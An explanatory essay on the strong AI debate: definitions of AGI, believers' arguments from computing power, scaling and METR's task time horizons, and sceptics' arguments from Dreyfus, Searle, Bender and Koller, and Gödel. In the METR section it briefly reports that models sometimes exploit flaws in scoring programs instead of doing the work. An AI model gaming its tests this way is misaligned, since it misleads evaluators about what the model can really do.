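# Believers and sceptics about strong artificial intelligence: whether it is possible, when it might arrive, and why researchers disagree

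## What strong AI means and what is disputed

Strong artificial intelligence (strong AI) is machine intelligence that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Most researchers now use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for roughly the same thing. The debate over strong AI is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, proposed that a machine able to pass for a human in written conversation should count as intelligent, and he thought computers would eventually match human intelligence. People who build or study AI systems still disagree about whether computers will do so and, if so, how soon.

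Believers hold that strong AI is possible and likely to arrive fairly soon. Some of them look forward to it and some dread it. Sceptics' views vary more. Some think strong AI is impossible, some think it is far off, and some think nobody can predict when it will arrive.

### Minds and abilities

An older meaning of "strong AI" comes from the American philosopher John Searle and still causes confusion. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) separated two claims about computers. Weak AI is the claim that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand them.

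Searle's main example was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but a person will answer that he didn't, and Schank's program could give the same sort of answer. Someone who accepts only weak AI will call this an instructive simulation, while someone who accepts strong AI in Searle's sense will say that the computer understood the story.

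Searle argued that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. His Chinese room thought experiment describes a man who gives fluent answers in a language he doesn't know by following rules. Searle had no objection to weak AI, and he accepted that a system could duplicate all of a native speaker's inputs and outputs without understanding a word. He also accepted that machines can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he counts brains as machines and rejects the idea that manipulating symbols is enough to produce thought.

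The current sense of strong AI concerns only what a system can do. A system that could do the work of a lawyer, a chemist and an accountant as well as people do would qualify, whether or not it understood anything. A person can therefore accept that strong AI in this sense is possible and deny that a program could produce a mind, or the reverse. Searle's position allows for a machine with every human ability and no mind. Conversely, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot might have the consciousness and desires of a dog but no grasp of human language. A program that could produce this would have created a mind of sorts but would be far from AGI.

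A successful argument against Searle's strong AI gives us reason to expect AGI later only if we also assume that some human abilities require real understanding.

### What counts as AGI

AGI concerns what a system can do, and agreement about it stops roughly there. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, keep their definition loose on purpose: AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of different tasks. Others want something they could check, and they have chosen different things to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions in use. Four of them give an idea of the range:

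- OpenAI's founding charter sets the bar at most economically valuable work, which leaves open what work counts and how much of it is "most".
- Some forecasters set it at the level of the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks, including the learning of new skills.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory, and compute a score. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.
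- "Transformative AI" is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This is a definition by effects, and abilities enter it only indirectly.

A system could meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, a system that did most paid intellectual work but needed a person to set its goals would meet OpenAI's definition but not those that require AI to form and pursue its own goals. Abilities may also stay uneven for a long time, superb in some fields and poor in others. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about such a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

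### Whether, when, and whether it would be good

People debating strong AI often mix up three questions: whether anyone can build it, when it will arrive if they can, and whether its arrival would be good or bad for people.

Public discussion often goes straight to whether AGI would be good or bad. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a short statement warning of catastrophic risk from AI, signed by many prominent researchers. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the alarm of "scientists and experts" as he put forward plans for governing the technology. Fisher and Severini object that he presented expert opinion as uniform when it is divided. Experts disagree about whether AGI would threaten people or benefit them, and about the logically prior question of whether the world is heading towards an AGI that transforms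 society.

Researchers who agree on one of these questions may disagree on another. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio. Hinton expects strong AI soon and fears it, and he left Google in May 2023 over his worries. LeCun also thinks strong AI is possible, but he thinks large language models (neural networks trained to predict text, the basis of today's leading systems) are the wrong route to it. He has for years dismissed warnings of existential danger as overblown.

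Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, who have both written well-known books on the subject, agree much more closely on timing than on how to feel about the prospect. Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, puts the merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s and calls it humanity's destiny. Bostrom, a philosopher, concluded in 2014 that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century, perhaps considerably sooner, and wrote *Superintelligence* largely about how it might end in disaster.

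The labels in common use cover only the last of the three questions. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, lists Dario Amodei among the doomers. But Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced systems, and he is not a sceptic about what AI can do. The same guide mentions LeCun alongside the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who both want AI development to go faster. That grouping is fair on the danger of AI but misleading on timing, because the go-faster camp regards the advance of technology as inevitable, while LeCun thinks the industry has bet on the wrong method.

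The questions depend on each other in only one way. Anyone who thinks strong AI is impossible has no reason to fear it or hope for it, but may still have many worries about existing AI.

### Fisher and Severini's scheme

The most careful attempt to sort the participants by what they expect, leaving aside what they want, is a scheme from Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University. They call the believers "transformationalists": people who largely take for granted that AI development could soon reach AGI and so alter the condition of society. On the other side are the "skeptics", who have little in common except disbelief that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak variant, depending roughly on how much certainty its members claim. (These uses of "strong" and "weak" have nothing to do with Searle's.)

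Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast for a while and then levelling off. But he argues that each new technology takes over from the last on a steeper curve, which keeps overall progress exponential. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and treats the outcome as inevitable. Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks a radical transformation is likely if present trends in technology continue and superintelligence (intelligence well beyond the human level) proves technically feasible, but he says that neither condition is guaranteed.

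The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis is a weak skeptic. He is as willing as Kurzweil to fit curves to the whole of history, and his research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book. But he thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for endless acceleration. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the levelling-off will take. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, is a strong skeptic. She points to the many obstacles between current AI and anything like AGI, and she doubts that long-range predictions about technology are worth making.

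The scheme usefully separates confidence from direction, but a stronger position doesn't always involve a more confident forecast. A strong transformationalist claims to know more about the future than a weak one does, while a strong skeptic often claims to know less. Fisher and Severini group the economist Daron Acemoglu with Boden partly because he refuses to forecast the effects of AI more than ten years out. They also include philosophers such as Searle, whom they read as holding that intelligence without biology may be impossible. Evidence might refute the claim that strong AI is impossible without refuting the claim that nobody can know its future.

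Searle is also hard to classify because his 1980 argument was about minds. He allowed that a program might match human performance without having a mind, so his argument alone gives no reason to doubt strong AI in the current sense.

LeCun doesn't clearly fit Fisher and Severini's categories either. He disagrees with the believers about which technical method will work, and Fisher and Severini deliberately set aside arguments about the limits of current methods to focus on the underlying assumptions about history. They also leave out whether AGI would be good or bad. Because they ask whether AI will transform society, their categories don't suit someone who believes AGI will be built within a few years but expects it to spread slowly, and so is somewhat sceptical about its consequences.

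### When a dispute about dates is a dispute about words

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on the labour market until 2045. They observe that both may be right. The computer scientist is predicting when a system with the relevant abilities will first exist, probably inside the company that made it, while the economist is predicting when AI will measurably change employment. Between those events, companies and public bodies build the system into their products and their work.

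That period could be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. It could also be short, because software spreads through existing networks. The chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. People can therefore disagree about the length of the gap even if they agree about when the machine will exist.

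Wording can affect forecasts even when two targets look almost identical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation.

Researchers disagree about more than definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that substantial disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition and has the same information, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation. They present this as a general finding from the literature and did not test it themselves, but disputes such as the one between Hinton and LeCun do seem to be about facts, particularly what current methods can achieve.

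### Reading a timeline

A person's timeline is their estimate of when strong AI will arrive. Because the year is uncertain, a timeline is better stated as probabilities by date than as a single year. For instance, someone might give 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 80 percent by 2100, with the remaining 20 percent covering the chance that it arrives later or never. Headlines usually report the median, the date by which the probability reaches 50 percent, which is 2045 in this example.

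Forecasts with the same median date can differ greatly. Two people might both have a median of 2045 for strong AI. One gives it a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and is almost certain it will arrive by 2060. The other gives it 25 percent by 2030 and only 60 percent by 2100, because she thinks current methods will either succeed quickly or stall. They should behave quite differently now, since only the second sees a substantial chance of strong AI within a few years.

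Real forecasts have this kind of spread. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to train a transformative system, using the human brain as a yardstick. Her median was around 2050, but she put substantial probability on the 2030s and 2040s, so anyone who remembered only the median would have thought her much more sceptical about the near term than she was. She has since moved her dates earlier.

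A median can also hide doubts about feasibility. If p is the probability that strong AI ever arrives, and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by year t given that it ever does, then the overall probability of arrival by year t is p × G(t). Someone who says "if it happens, my median is 2050" but gives it only a 60 percent chance of ever happening assigns 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, to arrival by 2050. Her unconditional median is later, possibly by many decades. A person who puts p below one half has no unconditional median, however soon she thinks strong AI would arrive if it did.

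## The believers' case that strong AI is near

To argue for a short timeline, believers have to show that strong AI is possible and that it will probably arrive within the next few years or decades. They say it is possible because brains are physical systems that already produce intelligence. They say it is near because computing power sets the pace of AI and grows predictably, larger systems have repeatedly proved better, and measured trends in what AI can do point to dates not far off.

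Many of the people who now make this case run AI companies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that they expect AGI in two to five years. The review discounts this somewhat, since optimists end up leading AI companies and have money to raise. But these leaders also see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and their forecasts of recent progress have been among the most accurate, even if too optimistic.

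Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked out much of this case by the late 1970s, long before these companies existed.

### Brains as proof that it is possible

Intelligence comes from brains. Brains are physical objects that obey physical law, and what one physical object does, another can in principle do too, so a machine can be intelligent. This argument doesn't depend on how current AI works.

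Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, added that evolution arrived at intelligence by trial and error. He reasoned that if a device were so hard to design that engineers could never build it, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature either. Evolution also seems to have produced intelligence more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Yet octopuses learn quickly, and one in a Cousteau film worked out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. Crows can take in seven objects without counting them, while people can take in only three or four, and birds do some of their learning with brain regions that mammals don't have.

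Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a problem with this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Any creature able to ask how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve, so it would see that evolution had succeeded even if success were extremely rare. Octopus intelligence helps address this problem, because humans could have asked the question whether or not octopuses were clever.

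In 1999 Moravec wrote that the argument assumes that a brain's behaviour comes entirely from physical law and that computers can simulate physical law. It would count against him, he said, if machines had as much computing power as a brain but still could not perform some human or animal skill, because brains would then have an ability that computers lack. He saw no evidence of such an ability.

Searle could accept the argument's opening steps, since he objected only to the claim that running a program is enough. The argument also gives no date. Evolution took about a billion years to get from the first nerve cells to people, and engineers can know that a thing is possible without knowing whether it will take them ten years or five hundred. Moravec expected them to be quick, as they had been with flight. Birds had always shown that flight was possible, but early aircraft builders lacked an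 engine powerful enough for its weight. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and he thought AI lacked sufficient computing power.

### Moravec's estimate

This was an unusual view at the time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was trying to make computers see, and he could tell they were far too slow. To work out how much faster they needed to be, he had to estimate how much computing it would take to match a given amount of nerve tissue. He based his estimate on the retina, which scientists understood well and whose work he could partly reproduce in a program.

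Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made the calculation as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
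3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.
4. In 1998 a typical AI or robotics program had about 500 MIPS to work with. The gap was a factor of 200,000, which is between 17 and 18 doublings.

The date then depends on how fast computers improve. Moravec thought their performance had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. 17.6 doublings would take until about 2033 at the first rate, 2024 at the second and 2016 at the third. He settled on the 2020s, and expected home computers to have the necessary power before 2030. He set the computer's price at about $1,000 because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person can do.

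In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had made an earlier version of the calculation, scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, and estimated ten trillion operations a second. *The Universal Robot* compares this to the work of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. His predicted date hardly changed, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

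Moravec checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. That made Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

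The estimate offered an explanation for AI's disappointing history. Although computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, AI researchers kept working on machines of about 1 MIPS, because funds were short and each new generation of hardware served more people at a lower price. By his conversion, 1 MIPS is less than the brainpower of a housefly, so thirty years of failure were weak evidence about whether AI could work. Once researchers' computing power began to rise in the 1990s, their programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

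In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and faster machines might not help with those. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Pressed further, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more power, but he maintained that under existing conditions computing power determined how fast AI advanced.

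Later events favour Moravec on this point, though Hanson's distinction also holds. Language was clearly a problem limited by knowledge, and programs with huge amounts of computing power learned to handle it. But those programs got their knowledge from text on the internet, and faster chips alone wouldn't have supplied it.

Anders Sandberg, who commented alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His rough estimate, based on the connections between groups of cortical neurons, was 100 times Moravec's. But with exponential growth, even a hundredfold error adds fewer than seven doublings, or about seven years at Moravec's fastest rate and 13 at his slowest.

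### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Projections like these fail if chips stop improving. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's Law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019, but argued that computing would keep improving because it had already continued through several changes of technology. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the 1890 US census. The machines used five successive technologies, each with its own S-curve: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Growth sped up across the series, from doubling every three years before 1950 to doubling every year by 2001. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

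Kurzweil also explained this with a simple model. Let V be the computing power available at a fixed price and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, growth is faster still. The model's weak point is the assumption that k is constant, since k would fall and growth would slow if useful discoveries became harder to find as the easy ones ran out.

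Kurzweil multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, yet Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 machine with this much power was about 2023, no later than Moravec's, partly because he assumed cheaper, specialised circuits and ever faster growth in computing power. He pointed out that large errors in the brain estimate shift the date by only a few years. Errors in the assumed rate of growth shift it much more.

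The computer scientist Jaron Lanier wondered whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines only made the trend clearer. Transport was a harder case for him, since it had levelled off and no new technology had taken over. He attributed this to better communications, which had met much of the need to travel. That may be right, but it means that a chain of S-curves can stop, and his law gives no way to predict which ones will.

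Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. He thought researchers would start by scanning thin slices of frozen tissue, and that by 2030 they would use robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries.

### Scaling and the bitter lesson

Believers now rely less on copying the brain and more on the observation that general learning methods improve with more computing power. The usual source is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards). Looking back over 70 years of AI, Sutton saw that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, which helped for a while and then held them back. The lesson was bitter because the researchers'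 expertise mattered so little in the end, when simpler programs won by using far more computation for search or learning.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues quantified the lesson for large language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly they predict the next piece of text. When computing power was the only limit, loss was proportional to about C^–0.05, where C is the computing power used in training, so ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11 percent. The gain was small but steady over several orders of magnitude, which let companies predict that a very expensive training run would produce a better model.

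The scaling laws predict a model's loss but not which skills a lower loss will bring, so believers appeal to experience. In 2022 LeCun gave an example of what he thought no model could learn from text, which was that an object on a table moves when you push the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer that question. This refutes his example but not his general point about understanding the physical world, though believers have collected many similar examples.

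Believers also point to 2024, when many observers thought progress from larger models was stalling. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model called o1 to reason through problems with checkable answers. On a set of science questions where GPT-4 had done little better than chance, o1 did about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. To believers, this looks like Kurzweil's pattern, in which a new method takes over as gains from an old one slow.

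Sutton himself doesn't think LLMs are the way to strong AI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. In his view they have no real goal in the world and don't learn from experience as they work. He agreed that they use massive computation, as his essay recommends. But they also depend on human knowledge in text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. He still thinks machines will surpass people. His essay therefore supports the claim that computation beats built-in expertise, but believers who cite it in support of today's LLMs go further than he does.

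### METR's time horizon

Moravec had to argue from computing power to ability because nobody had a general measure of ability. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, now has a partial one. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would need. A model then attempts each task several times. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

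P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, the shorter task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

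METR measured a 50 percent horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates show faster growth. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that the 80 percent horizon doubled every 4.2 months.

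METR's measure is least reliable for long tasks, which matter most to the believers' case. Timing skilled people on work that takes days is expensive, so METR has few long tasks, and a very capable model's score depends on a handful of them. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

A different problem is that models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and METR has to decide how to score those attempts. Counting them as failures shortens the horizon, which may be unfair if the model could have done the task without cheating. The horizon is longer if METR counts them as successes, but the model then gets credit for work it didn't do.

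The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals, automatic scoring and no colleagues to consult.

### A worked extrapolation

To estimate when a model will be able to do a month's work, we can count the doublings needed to reach about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year). Going from 16 hours to 167 is a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. For the 80 percent bar, the starting point in spring 2026 was a little over 3 hours, so reaching 167 hours takes about 5.7 doublings.

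| Success rate | Horizon in spring 2026 | Doublings needed | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | at least 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| 80 percent | about 3 hours | 5.7 | 23 months (early 2028) | 40 months (mid-2029) |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 percent delays the date by nine months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one, even if everyone agrees on the facts. An employer might well want 95 percent, which would delay it further.

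The 16-hour figure is a lower bound with a wide interval around it. If the true value was 32 hours, the 50 percent dates come forward by one doubling, which is four or seven months depending on the growth rate. Because growth is exponential, an error in the starting point has little effect on the forecast, just as an error about the brain had little effect on Moravec's. An error in the growth rate matters much more, and nobody has shown that either rate will last. Many believers expect growth to quicken once AI speeds up AI research.

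A model that passed this bar would complete half of a set of tidy, month-long software tasks. It would still fall well short of matching people across nearly all intellectual work. Believers must also argue that its skills will carry over to messier jobs and other fields, which METR's curve can't show.

### A date set decades ahead

Believers' confidence is better explained by a model that predicted a date long before deep learning, the method behind today's systems, took off than by excitement over a few impressive chatbots. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", cited Moravec's estimate in 1993. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also used estimates of the brain's processing power and made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Shane Legg, who later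 co-founded the AI company DeepMind, drew on such projections too. When AI improved dramatically in the early 2020s, people who knew this history saw a forecast coming true. Fisher and Severini find that many people who stopped using the word "singularity" seem to have kept the assumptions behind it.

The rapid progress of the 2020s is a fair reason to take the believers more seriously. Moravec noted in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea that strong AI was a few decades away and thought a few centuries more likely. He would have expected such rapid progress, but those researchers would not have. Strong AI still hasn't arrived by most definitions, though, so at most his date looks roughly right, and that doesn't show that his reasoning was sound.

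Fisher and Severini give the example of Henry Adams, an American historian who noticed in the early 1900s that coal extraction kept doubling. He turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" and extended it to human thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, though nobody now thinks that coal output explains the progress of AI.

Before Moravec arrived at the 2020s, his method had given him several earlier dates. In 1974, by his own later account, he thought an Apollo-scale project could supply the computing power in about ten years. In the essay he began in 1976, he proposed a way to reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s his estimate was about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. These dates assumed funding that never came, so they aren't simply failed predictions,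 but they show how much his estimates depended on assumptions about spending. He also didn't always expect a thinking machine as soon as the hardware was available. In 1999 he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

The hardware threshold has not been a good predictor of human-level AI. Moravec reported that in 2004 a university in Virginia linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about $6 million, and exceeded ten trillion operations a second. That was enough to match a human brain by his 1988 estimate, and it cost less than he had forecast. By then he had raised the requirement tenfold, but many machines later passed the higher figure too, and none of them had human-level intelligence.

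Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but an LLM's heaviest computing demand comes from training. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A computer with the power of one human brain, by Moravec's 1998 figure, would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many. He foresaw training on factory machines perhaps a thousand times more powerful than those in robots, but even these would need about six years.

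LLMs, which are trained to predict text, also came by a different route from those Moravec and Kurzweil expected. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec proposed to build intelligence from the bottom up, through generations of robots that would retrace the evolution of the brain, and Kurzweil expected to copy the brain from scans. Progress in the 2020s best supports their general claim that AI would improve as its computing power grew. Moravec defended that claim when his own adviser thought the computers of the day were fast enough.

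## The case that machines cannot have human-level intelligence

Most people who think strong AI is impossible agree with believers that brains are physical objects, and so that a physical thing can be intelligent. They dispute that engineers can therefore program a computer to be intelligent. Some argue that running a program is the wrong kind of process to produce intelligence. Others grant that a suitable program may exist but argue that nobody will ever find it.

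Only some of these arguments imply a limit on machines' behaviour. A machine that holds a conversation refutes any argument implying that no machine ever will, but it does not refute an argument like Searle's, which concerns only whether machines understand.

### Skill and written rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, attacked AI in a 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and AI*, and in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI programs of the time represented facts as symbols and processed them using rules that programmers had written. Dreyfus argued that written rules could never reproduce human skill.

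In his view, skill is mostly know-how. People recognise a face or find the right thing to say without comparing alternatives. They can do this because having a body, wants and a culture gives them a sense of the situation, which lets them see what matters and ignore the rest. A programmer who tried to write that sense down as rules would need further rules for when each one applies, and then more rules for applying those.

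John McCarthy held that a machine could represent all this knowledge in symbols, whether or not people do. Dreyfus called such assumptions hypotheses, which AI researchers would have to test by building programs that worked. They mostly failed. The programs that later learned to process images and language were statistical, and neural networks did best. Dreyfus said in 2007 that he figured he had won and the dispute was over.

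Dreyfus's success against programs built on written rules gives little support to doubts about neural networks. His argument assumes that a program's skill consists of explicit facts and rules, which is false for networks. Nobody writes a network a rule for recognising cats; it adjusts millions of numerical connections until it sorts the example pictures correctly. The computer underneath does follow rules, but they are for multiplying and adding and contain nothing about cats. In the same way, the laws of physics govern a person's neurons without containing any rules for recognising faces.

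To be useful, a neural network must generalise from its examples as people would, and Dreyfus also doubted that it could do this without something like human needs and a human body. In 1992 he and his brother Stuart retold what they called a legend about an army network trained to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

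Networks still pick up on the wrong features. But large language models can answer most questions about everyday life without having bodies, so much of the background that Dreyfus described must be recoverable from what people have written. The surviving part of his argument concerns skills that people rarely put into words, such as feeling that a screw has gone in crooked. We can find out whether robots can learn these skills by watching them.

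### The Chinese room

Searle's argument is about understanding, and it runs as follows:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rule book and passes out other characters, which make up answers as good as a native speaker's.
2. He doesn't understand any of the questions or answers.
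3. A computer running the same program does nothing that he isn't doing.
4. So the computer doesn't understand Chinese by running the program. The story would work for any other program too, so no program is enough for understanding.

The systems reply to Searle holds that the man is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

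Defenders of the systems reply answer that a man who had memorised the rules would have two separate sets of abilities, one for conversing in English and one for Chinese, and neither would have access to the knowledge behind the other. If we asked him in English whether he understands Chinese, his "no" would be evidence only about the English speaker. Neither side can independently check whether there is a second understander, and the debate has stayed roughly there.

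Proponents of the robot reply concede that the man in the room lacks any connection between the symbols and the things they stand for. They propose to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger has some causal link to hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols, and that he wouldn't know he was moving an arm. He also pointed out that the proponents had given up the claim he was attacking, because if understanding requires contact with the world, running a program isn't enough for it. He was right about that, but a computer-controlled robot might still understand.

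None of this limits what machines can do, as Searle accepted. He liked to say that a computer model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a model of understanding may not understand anything either. But a program that simulates a chess player really wins games, and one that simulated an accountant would produce accounts.

### Text without the world

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call the marks and sounds of a language its form, and define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text receives only form, so they concluded that it has no way to learn meaning.

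They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands talk over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander is fighting off a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful reply because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

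Unlike the Chinese room, this story ends in a failure that anyone could observe. In a small experiment, Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, the words "Three plus five equals". It couldn't do the sum, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented the same year as their paper, was also trained only on text, and it added two-digit numbers almost without error.

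Text seems to carry more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. Many people have written about bears and sticks, and their descriptions fit together because they describe the same world. A model that captures how they fit will predict text better than one that doesn't. Guerzhoy (2024) objects more generally, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, that whether a learner can work out how physical processes behave depends on its built-in biases and on what our universe is like. Arguing that it can't be done therefore requires evidence about our universe.

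Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some meaning if its data included a link to the world, and many current systems also train on images or on the results of running code. Their remaining objection depends on defining words as having meaning only when a speaker intends something by them. By that definition, a model could answer every question well and still mean nothing. That may be true, but like Searle's conclusion, it doesn't help us predict what the model will be able to do.

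### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, tried to derive a limit on machines from a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, one can construct a statement, G, that is true but that the system can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so her mind isn't equivalent to that system. Since the same reasoning applies to every such system, they concluded that her mind isn't equivalent to any computer program.

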